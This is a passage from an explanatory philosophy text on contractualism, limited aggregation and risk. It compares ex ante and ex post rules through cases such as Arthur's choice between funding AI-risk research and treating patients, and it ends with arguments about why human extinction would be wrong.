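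Lohmar doubts that anyone has worked out a plausible pluralist view, and points out that even a plausible one would leave Fischer with a much weaker conclusion. Contractualism would give us one reason to help people today, but preventing extinction might still be the best thing to do overall. Fischer regards the problem of statistical lives as "bad but not a dealbreaker", since every moral theory has some horrible implications. The ex ante rule captures an idea Fischer finds compelling, that we should protect the people we know to be most vulnerable, and Fischer thinks it deserves a place among the several theories we consult. Fischer also argues that other things are rarely equal in practice. Lohmar answers that the rule goes so badly wrong in possible cases that it deserves only negligible weight, even if those cases are rare.

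Lohmar seems right about the drawback of pluralism. Arthur can save 50 lives in expectation instead of ten patients, which is five expected lives for each patient. Frick would give up two expected lives to save Jones but perhaps not 20, and doesn't say exactly where the limit is. So someone who agrees with Frick about both mines still doesn't know what Arthur should do, and can't work it out from the ex ante rule.

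### Long-term projects that are likely to work

None of this weakens the claims of future people whom we can help reliably, which is why Curran exempts money left in trust. But the trust would have to be very secure. If it has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has only about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years, so someone whose life depended on it then would have a claim of 5. If the annual chance of failure is 0.1%, the trust has about a 74% chance of lasting that long, and the person's claim would be 74.

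Even a secure trust may give nobody a strong claim. If it will choose its patients from a whole continent, each resident has only a small chance of treatment, so the ex ante rule might favour a trust that serves one village, even if it saves fewer lives. Any possible person also has only a minute chance of existing, which Heikkinen thinks may weaken even claims against a future of intense suffering. Giving the claim to whoever is ill in 300 years would avoid this problem, but the claim would no longer be ex ante, because "whoever is ill" picks out different people depending on what happens.

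Speeding up progress would benefit nearly everyone in later generations. If incomes grow by 2% a year, bringing progress forward by five years would make people about 10% richer at any given time. But no single donor could achieve that. If a donation brought progress forward by an hour, somebody earning $20,000 a year would gain about five cents a year. As with Lisa's foundation, the benefit is reliable but trivial.

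Some people would gain much more than five cents. Suppose a disease kills 365,000 people a year, and research brings its cure forward by one day. This saves about 1,000 people. But if 100 million people are at risk and nobody knows who would have died that day, each of them gains a one-in-100,000 chance of being saved, and the strongest ex ante claim to the research is 0.001.

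## Counting whoever would be harmed when a catastrophe strikes everyone or no one

Bringing a cure forward by one day looks far more valuable if we measure claims ex post. We can't name the 1,000 or so people it would save, but each would otherwise die, so "whoever dies that day" has as strong a claim as a patient in front of us. Likewise, if a secure trust serves a whole continent, the claim of whoever will need it is no weaker. Longtermists who accept limits on adding up claims may therefore hope that measuring them ex post will let them keep their view.

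The rule owes much to the philosopher Michael Otsuka, whose cases are the subject of detailed discussion in Steuwer (2021). *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* describes one in which a comet will spread a deadly pathogen unless the government stops it, and both ways of stopping it have a side effect. In the first, Bob Johnson of Florida would lose his leg. The second would set a giant roulette wheel spinning over California, and its ball would kill exactly one of 40 million people at random. Each Californian faces only a one-in-40-million risk, so Bob has the strongest ex ante claim. Otsuka would still let Bob lose his leg, because the alternative is certain to kill someone, even though nobody can yet know who.

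Otsuka then replaces the wheel with 40 million guns, each of which has a separate one-in-40-million chance of killing the person below it. Now there is some chance that nobody will die. We might decide that ex post claims exist only when somebody is sure to come to harm, but Steuwer thinks that line is arbitrary. If a coin toss will harm either A or B, it can hardly matter that the coin might land on its edge and harm neither. Ex post theorists do better to discount claims, as in the independent version of Side Effects:

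*claim of the nth person to die = fall in the chance that at least n people die × size of the harm*

In Dose Distribution, whoever would fall ill without the vaccine has an ex post claim of 100, about the same as Bernard's. Curran adds a version with only a 60% chance that one of the five falls ill, which reduces the claim to 60.

### 5,000 deaths or 100 million

Curran argues that this rule helps longtermists much less than it seems to. In a case called Chancy Treatment, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease. We can either give all of them a cheap pill that removes the risk or pay for an expensive treatment that will almost certainly cure one man who already has the disease. Ex ante, the man's claim has a strength of almost 100, while each of the others has a claim of strength 0.005.

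If the risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without the pill, and almost certainly between 4,700 and 5,300. Ex post, then, there are thousands of claims as strong as the patient's. Even non-aggregationists can hand out the pill, provided they think we should save the greater number when claims are equal.

Now suppose the risk is correlated, so that there is a 99.995% chance that nobody will die and a 0.005% chance that all 100 million will. There is no possible outcome in which 5,000 people die. Each of the 100 million still has a claim, but we have to discount it by 99.995%, because there is a 99.995% chance that the pill will make no difference.

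| Without the pill | Independent risks | Correlated risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected deaths | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chance that anyone dies | Almost 100% | 0.005% |
| Claim of the first person to die | Almost 100 | 0.005 |
| Claim of the 10,000th person to die | Almost 0 | 0.005 |
| Sum of the ex post claims | 500,000 | 500,000 |

A full aggregationist sees no difference between the two versions, because the claims add up to the same total. In the correlated version, someone who compares claims one at a time has to treat the patient, since his claim is about 20,000 times as strong as anyone else's. As with Moreno's sinking ship, ex post claims are no stronger here than ex ante ones.

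Like Moreno, Curran thinks that most of the catastrophes longtermists worry about would strike everyone or no one. In Catastrophic Risk, each of the 100 million inhabitants therefore has the same claim to Arthur's AI research ex post as ex ante, namely 0.00005.

### What we can reasonably expect

Limited aggregationists could still fund the research if they thought such faint claims were relevant. Curran denies that they are, because he distinguishes an act's expected value from what we can reasonably expect to result from it. If the risks in Arthur's country were independent, he could tell the ten patients that if he had paid for their treatment, about fifty other people would have died. With a correlated risk, the research still saves fifty lives in expectation, but he can't tell the patients that fifty others would have died, because he is almost certain that nobody else would have.

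Curran thinks an average over possible outcomes has no moral importance in itself, but is useful when we can use it to predict what will happen, and so what we can say to the people we don't help. Curran therefore rejects the principle that Steuwer calls Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss. Victor Tadros also thinks that the spread of outcomes matters. For example, he would distinguish one certain death from a 50% chance of exactly one death and a 25% chance of two, although the average is one death either way.

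This distinction has some merit, since the average roll of a die is 3.5 but nobody expects to roll a 3.5. It is less convincing when we vary how closely people's risks are linked. Suppose the 100 million people in Chancy Treatment live in separate regions, and the disease will kill either everyone in a region or nobody there.

| Number of regions | People in each | Chance that anyone dies | Strongest ex post claim |
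| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 1 | Almost 100% | Almost 100 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 99% | 99 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 39% | 39 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 5% | 5 |
| 1 | 100 million | 0.005% | 0.005 |

In every row, each person has a 0.005% risk and the average number of deaths is 5,000. Curran can accept that the claims get weaker, since we are less and less likely to save anybody as we go down the table. But if the question is whether we "reasonably expect" to save a life, the answer should change at some point, and it's hard to say where. With 10,000 regions, there is a 61% chance that nobody will die, but if anybody does, at least 10,000 people will.

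The rule can also go against what everybody would want. Suppose we must choose which of two dangers a million people will face. Under the first, exactly one of them, chosen at random, will die. Under the second, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that they will all die. The first gives somebody a claim of 100, while the second gives nobody a claim above 0.1, so an ex post non-aggregationist chooses the second, even though it makes each person a thousand times more likely to die.

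Curran notes that ex post views violate the ex ante Pareto principle, and thinks this is awkward for longtermists who rely on them. It seems just as awkward for the case against longtermism, because here the violation comes from giving so little weight to a danger that everyone shares. Returning to the ex ante rule would avoid the violation, but that rule has its own problems with statistical lives.

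Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, identifies a related defect. If we attend only to the chance that *someone* will suffer, we overlook how bad the worst case is for everybody else in it. Curran does list a claim for each of the 100 million, but the length of the list doesn't affect the verdict. A non-aggregationist compares them with the patient one by one, and a limited aggregationist who finds them irrelevant discards them all. A 0.005% chance of 100 million deaths then counts for no more than a 0.005% chance of one. (We could judge which claims are relevant before discounting them, but Curran thinks this would make us unworkably cautious.)

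It is also unclear who holds the strong claims when the risks are independent. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, describes a lottery with 100 million tickets in which 99 million people hold one ticket each, and anyone whose number comes up dies. There is a 99% chance that somebody will die, so under the ex post rule there is a claim of strength 99. If Bill were the only person with a ticket, his claim would have a strength of 0.000001. But Bill's risk is the same in both cases, and every other ticket holder is in the same position as Bill, so Francis concludes that none of them can hold the strong claim.

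Otsuka would answer that the victim will be a real person whom we can't yet identify. Francis replies that this makes the strength of someone's claim depend on how many other people are in danger. An ex post theorist could accept that, but it is hard to reconcile with assessing people's claims one by one. If Francis is right, nobody in Chancy Treatment has a stronger claim when the risks are independent than when they are correlated. Curran would then have to distinguish the two cases by something other than individual claims.

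### A volcano above a city

The verdict on correlated risks also counts against some ordinary public spending. In Curran's case Natural Disaster, a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million inhabitants of the city below it. An engineering project would make the city safe, but it would use up the money needed to treat Donald, who lives far away and will otherwise die. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation. But each inhabitant has a claim of only 0.05, whether ex ante or ex post, and Donald's is about 2,000 times as strong.

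Most people think that a government may protect the city, and probably that it must. Francis mentions similar choices, such as whether to prepare for an unlikely pandemic or spend the money on medical care now, and whether to pay for civil defence in case of nuclear war. Curran admits that contractualists would find it very hard to give up such precautions, and suggests in the 2025 article that perhaps no moral theory can consistently require us to stop the train in Late Train and also let us attend to risks like these. The outlook is more hopeful in the chapter that introduces Natural Disaster, which offers two ways in which protecting the city might differ from most work on the far future.

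### Judging programmes instead of projects

Curran first points out that we can assess a general policy instead of a single project. A government can run a programme that covers many floods, earthquakes and eruptions, some of which will happen. Curran compares a single project to a lottery ticket with a small chance of saving 100,000 people, and a programme to one ticket in each of many such lotteries. If each ticket has a one-in-1,000 chance of winning, the chance of at least one win with *n* tickets is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 tickets and 95% for 3,000. The strongest ex post claims therefore rise from 0.1 for a single project to 95 for a programme of 3,000 projects.

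So we may need to enter more lotteries than there are tickets in each. We could be certain of winning with only 1,000 tickets if they were all the tickets in one lottery. Curran thinks some programmes, such as a set of measures against flooding in a single town, are more like holding every ticket in one lottery.

Curran argues that longtermists would need an impractical number of projects to justify their own in the same way. Arthur's donation has a one-in-two-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, so it would take about six million independent projects like it to reach a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. In practice, the projects wouldn't be fully independent, since many would rely on the same models and assumptions.

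However many projects work against extinction, their combined chance of making the difference is also limited by the risk of extinction itself. This is because humanity can die out only once, whereas three thousand towns can have three thousand separate floods. If the risk of extinction is 10%, even a programme that eliminated it would have only a 10% chance of making the difference.

Curran concedes that appealing to programmes doesn't solve every problem. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth considering, but a claim of 70 is weaker than a patient's claim of 100, so a strict non-aggregationist has to favour the patient. (The same is true of a claim of 95, unless we ignore small discounts, as Curran is willing to do.) Curran suggests that contractualists could either accept this or move to limited aggregation. Claims of 70 are presumably relevant to claims of 100,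 so we could then add them up. If the programme would save 100,000 people and the same money could treat 3,000 patients, the claims would total 7 million for the programme and 300,000 for the patients.

A second difficulty is that a programme can be justified even if it includes useless projects. Suppose we add a warning siren too quiet for anyone to hear to a programme of 3,000 good projects. The enlarged programme still has a 95% chance of saving 100,000 people, so it is still justified, even if the siren costs as much as Donald's treatment. Judging each project by what it adds would rule out the siren, but it would also rule out the good projects, because dropping any one of them lowers the chance of at least one success by only about 0.005 percentage points.

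Curran acknowledges that, on the ex post view, a group of acts can be right even though each act would be wrong on its own. Curran's reply depends on this feature, which philosophers usually count against the view. So an official who controls the budget for one volcano, and has no say over any other disaster, still has no answer to Donald.

### Unlikely disasters and unreliable remedies

Curran's other reply applies to individual projects. A project may have little chance of saving anyone because the disaster is unlikely to happen, or because the remedy is unlikely to work. Earthquake-resistant buildings and evacuation plans reliably save lives when a disaster happens, so the main uncertainty is whether one will happen. Curran thinks the far future is different because, even if a catastrophe is very likely, we can't confidently do much about it.

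Over any fixed period, this distinction doesn't affect anyone's claim, which depends only on how much we lower the risk. But Curran argues that the first kind of claim grows as we look further ahead, because an unlikely disaster will probably happen sooner or later, while a doubtful remedy doesn't become more reliable with time. In a city with a 2% chance of a severe earthquake each year, strong buildings that last a century have an 87% chance of saving lives.

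The volcano is a much harder case. If the risk is 0.05% per year, the engineering project has a 5% chance of saving anyone within a century, 39% within a thousand years and 95% within six thousand. Few engineering projects last that long. Even if this one did, later generations might have built something similar anyway, in which case we should count only the years before they would have built it.

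When we look that far ahead, the strong claim belongs to whoever lives below the volcano when it erupts, perhaps thousands of years from now. That person's claim is an odd reason for a government to protect its present citizens. Curran calls it peculiar that contractualism can favour some long-term projects in this way.

It also fits awkwardly with something Curran likes about the ex post rule, which is that the rule stops us from trying to reduce risks that are already tiny. For instance, the rule lets us ignore Pascal's mugger, a stranger who demands money to prevent some unimaginably large catastrophe and who has a tiny chance of telling the truth. But the risk from the volcano is tiny too. Curran can separate the two cases only by saying that the volcano will probably erupt eventually, while the mugger's story won't become any more likely.

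### Existential risks we can reliably reduce

Neither reply depends on whether anyone would survive the disaster, so an existential risk could in principle qualify in the same way as an earthquake. Asteroids are a natural candidate, since a system for deflecting them might be very reliable. But if an asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping us out each century, the system would have to work for 300 million years to have a 95% chance of preventing our extinction. The ex post rule more strongly supports defences against smaller asteroids, which hit us more often and do far less damage.

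Other near-term risks may be larger. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill everyone, and that we could build a system that would reliably stop it. Over 3,000 years, the system would have a 95% chance of saving whoever was alive when the pandemic struck. But if people would otherwise build the same system in fifty years, building it now would save people only if the pandemic struck before then, which has a 5% chance of happening.

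A claim of 5 is too weak for strict non-aggregationists, who will treat a dying patient instead. Limited aggregationists may disagree, because a claim of 5 seems to pass Curran's Sacrifice Test. Surely you may refuse to run a 5% risk of death to save a stranger. If claims of 5 are relevant to claims of 100, the claims of eight billion people will outweigh those of any group of fewer than 400 million dying patients. This argument does not depend on either of Curran's replies.

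The argument needs somebody who can change the risk by whole percentage points. A large government might manage that, but if 10,000 donors share the cost of the system equally, each of them lowers the risk by only 0.0005 points. No donor could justify their donation to a dying patient by pointing to their own contribution. They would have to appeal to the programme as a whole, and a donor who had paid for something useless could make the same appeal.

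## Rules that let a small risk of mass death count

Under both of the usual rules, a limited aggregationist who accepts Curran's view of relevance must tell Arthur to treat his ten patients, because the claims of the 100 million people at risk from AI shrink almost to nothing before he asks whether they are relevant. Anyone who dislikes this verdict can look for another rule, but that rule should still prevent any number of trivial harms from outweighing a serious harm to one person, and it shouldn't make ordinary life impossible.

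Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, lists four things such a rule should do:

- Let enough small risks of death outweigh one person's large risk of death.
- Never let headaches outweigh one person's high risk of death, however many headaches there are.
- Let enough headaches or similar trifles outweigh a very small risk of death. We may drive to the shop for popcorn, although we might kill someone on the way.
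- Still let them do so when many small risks add up. Over enough trips for popcorn, someone will almost certainly die.

The usual ex ante rule fails at the first item on this list, because it requires saving one known person rather than any number of people who are each at low risk. The last item is the most controversial, because it allows a person to die for the sake of trivial benefits.

### Deciding relevance before discounting

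Curran credits Kacper Kowalczyk with a simple alternative, which is to decide which claims are relevant by looking only at the size of the harm, and discount for probability afterwards. Death from AI is as bad as death from disease, so all 100 million claims are relevant to the patients' claims. After discounting, they add up to 5,000, compared with almost 1,000 for the patients, so Arthur should fund the research.

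Curran replies with a counterexample. A new flight path over a remote island would greatly shorten many journeys, but would expose the island's only inhabitant to a minute risk that a plane will fall on them. Surely we may open the route. Suppose the risk is one in a billion, and a million passengers each save time worth 0.01. The passengers' claims then total 10,000, and the islander's is 0.0000001. But because inconvenience is irrelevant to death, Kowalczyk's rule discards the passengers' claims before considering how unlikely the accident is. The rule would therefore forbid us from ever imposing any risk of death for the sake of minor benefits.

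We might try to repair the rule by judging relevance separately within each possible outcome. If the plane falls, the islander's death makes the passengers' convenience irrelevant. If it doesn't fall, no serious harm competes with their convenience, so it counts. The plane almost certainly won't fall, so the rule favours the passengers, and Arthur still funds the research.

However, the repaired rule fails when the risk of death is high. Suppose Ted has a 99% chance of dying, and we can either save him or spare 99 million people a broken finger. In the 1% of outcomes where Ted would have survived, there is no death to make the broken fingers irrelevant. If each finger counts for 1, they contribute 990,000 to the total, against 99 for Ted. Francis rejects the outcome-by-outcome rule for this reason. Lazar finds the same fault in the orthodox method of averaging over outcomes, which can let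 a one-in-ten chance of a headache for each of a billion people outweigh one person's 99% chance of dying.

### From statistical lives to small risks

In Francis's central case, there is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will be killed, and 100 Texans will certainly die unless we save them. We can help only one group, and we know everyone's name. Protecting New York saves 800 lives in expectation, but almost certainly saves nobody. Francis argues that we should protect New York, relying on two ideas that many limited aggregationists already accept.

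One problem for the ex ante rule is that statistical lives matter, so we shouldn't save one known patient rather than a million strangers picked at random. Francis doubts that Frick's pluralism can rescue the rule from this problem. If we can add up wellbeing without limit, enough headaches will again outweigh a death. If we can find a limit that gives the right answers under risk, that limit is the rule we were looking for, and the ex ante rule seems to add nothing.

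The other idea, which Francis calls the Individualist Restriction on Claims, is that the strength and relevance of your claim can't depend on how many other people are in your position. It is weaker than Scanlon's restriction because it lets us add relevant claims together once we have assessed them one at a time. It explains why the passengers in Late Train can't make their delays relevant by pointing out how many of them there are.

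The ex post rule violates this restriction. Suppose we can either stop Francis's lottery with 99 million ticket holders or spare 99 million other people a broken finger. The ex post rule treats the broken fingers as irrelevant, because somebody will almost certainly die in the lottery. But if Bill held the only ticket, the broken fingers would surely be relevant, since we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital even though this puts pedestrians at tiny risk.

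The positive argument has four steps:

1. A lottery will pick 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save those 800 or save Ted, who will otherwise certainly die. We should save the 800, and we should do so because their claims count. So a claim against a one-in-10,000 risk of death is relevant to a claim against certain death.
2. Relevance can't depend on how many people share a claim. A New Yorker who faced this risk alone would therefore have a relevant claim too.
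3. For the same reason, it makes no difference if one event would kill either all eight million or none of them, since each person's risk is still one in 10,000.
4. The New Yorkers' claims are therefore relevant to the Texans'. Each has a strength of 0.01, so they total 80,000, against 10,000 for the Texans.

The argument works for any harm and any probability, so Francis concludes that a claim against even a small risk of a harm is always relevant to a claim against the certainty of that harm.

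Curran could resist the first step by arguing that we should save the 800 because 800 people really will die, a reason that doesn't apply when the risk is correlated. But each New Yorker faces the same risk either way, so the difference can't lie in any individual's claim. To make this reply, Curran would have to give up the restriction, and with it the most natural explanation of why the late passengers can't combine their claims. That is a serious objection to the reply, though perhaps not a decisive one, since Lazar limits adding without accepting the restriction.

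Francis also denies that it would be disrespectful to tell the Texans that we had protected eight million people from a small risk of death. Curran, by contrast, finds it disrespectful to tell Arthur's patients something similar. The much smaller risks in Arthur's case may explain some of the disagreement, but the four steps would apply there just as well.

### Claims with three kinds of strength

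The conclusion requires a claim against a tiny risk of death to be strong enough to count against certain death, yet too weak to make a broken finger irrelevant. Francis resolves this apparent conflict by separating three things that we usually measure together: how much a claim adds to the total, how strong a competing claim it can still count against, and how far it can make other claims irrelevant.

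Under the rule that Francis proposes, a person's expected loss determines how much their claim adds and which other claims it makes irrelevant. But whether their claim still counts against a strong rival depends on the worst harm they might suffer, with no discount for probability. Francis calls this view "Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance". Here is how it applies to Arthur's choice:

| | Ten patients | 100 million people |
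| --- | --- | --- |
| Each claim's ability to count against a strong rival | 100 | 100 |
| Each claim's power to make others irrelevant | Almost 100 | 0.00005 |
| What each claim adds to the total | Almost 100 | 0.00005 |
| Total | Almost 1,000 | 5,000 |

Neither group's claims make the other's irrelevant, so Arthur compares the totals and funds the research. The rule also permits the flight path. The islander's claim would count against any competing claim, but it is far too weak to make the passengers' convenience irrelevant.

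Judging a claim's relevance by the worst harm that someone might suffer causes a problem in Late Train, though. Being late might very occasionally kill a passenger, for instance one who runs for a connection and falls under a bus. If that possibility makes a passenger's whole claim relevant, and each claim has a strength of 0.01, just over 10,000 passengers would outweigh the man on the track.

A defender could divide each claim into parts, and let only the part that concerns death count against the man. If being late has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing each passenger, this part has a strength of 0.0000001. It would then take more than a billion passengers to outweigh the man. This result is much easier to accept, because delaying that many passengers would kill more than one of them on average.

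Francis acknowledges another gap, in how we identify the people who have claims. Suppose a virus will kill Superman and do lesser harm to everyone else in a city, and we know only that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne. We could count one claim against certain death or two claims against a 50% risk, and the choice may decide whom we should help. Francis proposes describing people in a way that matches their own view of their risks, at least when they know as much as we do. This works for Arthur's case if nobody in the country knows more than he does. It is harder to apply to people who will live in 2500, since they have no view of their risks yet.

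### One death or millions of migraines

Suppose that one Californian, chosen at random, will die unless we prevent it, but we could instead spare everyone in Texas a migraine. If a death counts for 100 and there are 40 million Californians, each has a claim of only 0.0000025, which is too weak to make a migraine irrelevant. If a migraine counts for 0.01, the claims of 30 million Texans total 300,000, against 100 for the Californians. Under Francis's rule, we should therefore prevent the migraines and let somebody die.

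In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) uses risk to argue that no partially aggregative view can be adequate. According to Francis, Horton makes two objections to verdicts like this one. The first is that it is bizarre to save a known person rather than prevent any number of migraines, but to prevent the migraines when we don't know who will die. The second is that a view that lets migraines outweigh such deaths doesn't really capture the intuition that lives come first, which was the reason for limiting aggregation.

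Francis replies that a known victim has a powerful complaint, and that nobody has one when each person's risk is tiny. To show that this difference matters to us, Francis considers in-flight entertainment systems. Air pollution kills about 3.3 million people a year, and making these systems accounts for between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, their production kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Few people think it obvious that we should stop making them. But if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy, closing the factories would seem much more reasonable.

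The example shows that people react differently to the two kinds of death, but it is less clear that they should. We may tolerate deaths from pollution only because we never see which deaths it caused. Treating the two kinds differently also looks harder to justify when we have more than one decision to make. Suppose we have decided to prevent the migraines, and then learn that the Californian who will die is called Maria. On this view, we now have to save her instead. But we would have changed our minds whatever name we had learned, so it is hard to see why learning the name should matter.

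In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu thinks risk is not the source of Horton's challenge, because exactly similar arguments apply without uncertainty. According to Wu, partial aggregation conflicts with some principles about choices over time, but we have independent reasons to reject those principles. If so, Francis's rule may be no worse off than partial aggregation already was. That will reassure people firmly committed to limiting aggregation more than those still deciding.

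The same feature of the rule affects Arthur. Suppose he could also fund a clinic that would cure 600,000 headaches, each counting for 0.01. Nobody at risk from AI has a claim strong enough to make a headache irrelevant, so the clinic beats the research by 6,000 to 5,000. But the research beats treating the ten patients, and treating the patients beats the clinic, so the rule ranks the three options in a cycle.

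Francis accepts that limited aggregation can produce such cycles even without risk. For cycles of that kind, Lazar suggests treating the options as tied and choosing whichever does most for overall wellbeing, which here would mean curing headaches while ten people die.

### How much one person must give up

Lazar, like Voorhoeve, connects relevance with what we must give up to help others, but thinks our duties to rescue also depend on how many people we could save.

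Suppose terrorists will attack a subway station and an airport lounge. Each attack would kill 100 people on average, but more people pass through the subway, so each of them has a lower risk. It would be strange if you had to accept much more danger to prevent the airport attack than the subway attack. Your duty seems to depend on how much risk you must bear to avert 100 expected deaths.

In Arthur's choice, each of the 100 million would be obliged to accept a risk of five in ten million to save ten lives, so on Lazar's approach none of them has a claim. Curran's Sacrifice Test gives the same result. But Lazar would then ask whether a patient would be obliged to give up his own life to avert fifty expected deaths. The Sacrifice Test omits this question because it compares people one at a time.

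Lazar develops two "hybrid" rules from this idea. Under the first, a patient has a claim unless he would be required to make the sacrifice. Most people would probably say that nobody is required to die to save fifty strangers. If so, only the patients have claims, and Arthur treats them. If the research would avert a million expected deaths, the patients might lose their claims. Lazar finds this rule wasteful, because following it might mean preventing half an expected death when we could have prevented 99.

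Under the second hybrid, people's claims give way once equally serious risks outweigh them in total. Fifty expected deaths outweigh ten, so Arthur should do what is best for expected wellbeing and fund the research. No number of headaches can outweigh the claim of someone with a 90% chance of dying. But if one unknown person in a billion will die, nobody has a claim, and enough headaches can outweigh the death. Lazar accepts this, so Horton's objections apply to the second hybrid as much as to Francis's rule.

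For people who can't accept it, Lazar describes an ex post rule that resembles Kowalczyk's but tests claims on both sides. The islander has a claim against death. The passengers keep theirs too, because nobody would have to give up a shorter flight to spare the islander a one-in-a-billion risk. We then discount the claims and add them up, which permits the flight path. The rule also supports funding Arthur's research, since Lazar shows that it favours the better expected outcome whenever the possible harms are equally serious. It supports saving the unknown Californian as well, because anyone would have to put up with a migraine to prevent an expected death.

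The rule runs into trouble when small risks accumulate. If 100,000 people each have a one-in-100,000 risk of death, there is one expected death, and headaches, however many, don't count against it. The rule therefore permits a single drive to buy popcorn but forbids a policy of allowing such trips. Lazar thinks the rule's defenders would need to explain why a series of acts can be permissible when a single act with the same overall risk would be wrong.

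Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, offers a possible way out by arguing that different cases call for different models of risk. On this view, when the people who might end up harmed have a duty to waive their claims for the sake of others, we should assess the risk ex ante. That might cover drivers, who all gain from being allowed on the road, but it doesn't obviously cover the islander, who gains nothing from the flights.

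The main options compare as follows:

| Rule | What Arthur should fund | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance first, then discounting | Research | Forbids the flight path |
| Relevance within each outcome | Research | Lets broken fingers outweigh a 99% risk of death |
| Francis's rule | Research | Lets migraines outweigh a death if nobody knows whose it will be |
| Lazar's first hybrid | Treatment, unless a patient would have to die to save fifty | May save far fewer lives than we could |
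| Lazar's second hybrid | Research | Lets headaches outweigh a death if nobody knows whose it will be |
| Lazar's ex post rule | Research | Forbids policies that permit everyday risks |

### How far this helps longtermists

Jakob Lohmar thinks the more plausible ways of limiting aggregation are compatible with reducing existential risk. A 2023 talk in the University of Oxford's *DPhil Seminar* defended a similar conclusion. It argued that the usual ex ante and ex post rules fit poorly with longtermism but are highly implausible, and that amending them to remove the implausibility makes them compatible with longtermism.

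Lohmar finds it plausible that a small chance of a much better life gives someone a more significant claim than the enjoyment of part of a football match, but that depends on how small the chance is. Many people would accept a one-in-two-million risk of death to see a match, and they probably do so whenever they drive to one. If significance is measured by expected benefit, the match is more significant than a chance that small. Lohmar needs something like Francis's distinction, on which a claim can be too weak to exclude the match and still count against a death.

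Francis's conclusion also sets no lower limit on the probability of saving people. A one-in-10¹⁵ chance of saving 10²⁴ people is worth a billion lives in expectation, so it would outweigh the certain deaths of 100 million. We can't easily ignore risks below some cutoff, because a large enough lottery could put each person's risk below it and still be sure to kill many people. Anyone who shares Curran's doubts about averages will think the argument has gone wrong, since the 100 million would almost certainly die without anyone being saved.

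These rules also leave open whether people who would never exist have claims. Suppose an act lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. It would save an expected 80 of the eight billion people now alive, and Francis's rule would allow that to outweigh the certain deaths of 79 people. We reach the million expected lives implied by Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate only if we also count the 10¹⁴ people who might come later and treat never being born as a harm to them.

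## Why human extinction would be wrong if lost lives are not added up

Someone who thinks that never being born harms nobody can still believe that human extinction would be a catastrophe. It is harder for them to explain why, beyond the deaths it would involve.

Derek Parfit raised the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. As Moreno explains, humanity could recover fully from the first war, but the second would destroy its whole future. Nicholas Beckstead, Nick Bostrom and other longtermists later built on this idea.

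With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. If only these deaths matter, the step from the first war to the second is about 1% as bad as the step from peace to the first war. If we also count the 10¹⁴ future people of the restricted estimate, the second step is more than 12,000 times as bad as the first. So anyone who agrees with Parfit that the second step is worse, but won't add up lives that never begin, needs another explanation of why it is worse.

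Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The key difference from extinction seems to be that other people will outlive them, which leaves the question of why that should matter so much.

### The burdens of dying out

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes Going Extinct, which is a process, from Being Extinct, which is the state that follows. Finneron-Burns thinks that if extinction would be wrong, it is because of what the process does to people. The 2017 paper "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" considers four possible reasons:

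1. Extinction would prevent a great many people from being born.
2. The world would lose rational life and civilisation.
3. Existing people would suffer pain or death.
4. Existing people would suffer psychological trauma.

Finneron-Burns argues that contractualists can accept only the last two of the four reasons. The first fails because people who never exist have no standpoint. The second, the loss of civilisation, is an impersonal reason, so the personal-reasons restriction excludes it. Someone who would be miserable without civilisation can object to losing it, but that objection falls under the fourth reason.

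Contractualists may still regret the loss of civilisation. Scanlon's theory covers only what we owe to each other, and he allows that impersonal values, such as the value of a natural wonder, give us reasons of another kind. On this view, extinction could be a terrible loss without that loss wronging anyone.

The position is still hard to accept in Parfit's comparison. Suppose we could either turn the first war into peace or turn the second war into the first. Finneron-Burns's reasons favour the former, because it saves 7.92 billion people instead of 80 million. A contractualist can reply that Parfit was asking which outcomes are worse, not which acts are wrong. But many people who share Parfit's view would also think it more important to turn the second war into the first.

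Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, defend the first reason. They argue that Finneron-Burns and Frick simply assume that merely possible people can't have claims, and that nothing in contractualism requires this. If they are right, contractualists can count possible people's claims to exist, but they still have to decide how serious those claims are and answer Finneron-Burns's worry that someone could then reject every principle.

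Finneron-Burns doesn't seem to have abandoned this position, since the 2024 book still denies that anyone has an interest in existing.

### Dying out by choice

If only burdens on existing people count, whether extinction is wrong depends on how it happens:

| How humanity ends | Burden on people alive at the time | Wrong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A war kills everyone | Pain, terror and early death | Yes |
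| Everyone dies painlessly in their sleep without having agreed to it | Early death | Yes |
| Someone secretly sterilises the whole population | Losing the chance to have children, and growing old with nobody younger around | Yes |
| Everyone freely decides not to have children, and nobody suffers as a result | None | No |

The last case is less realistic than it sounds. Suppose everybody agrees to stop having children and the last baby is born in 2030. By 2100, that person will be 70 and everyone else will be older, so nobody younger will be left to grow food or work in hospitals. Phasing out births more slowly would not avoid this, because there would still be a last child. This child had no say in the agreement and actually exists, so contractualists can count the child's complaint without settling whether possible people have claims. A voluntary extinction would therefore be blameless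 only if the last people could live decently to the end.

In *A good exit*, Handfield asks what reasons there are to delay the end of our species, given that it won't exist forever. Handfield argues that the most important ones will come from the attachments and projects of the final few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but Handfield expects these to end up favouring a quicker end, which could leave our descendants with a tragic conflict between the impartial reasons and their own attachments.

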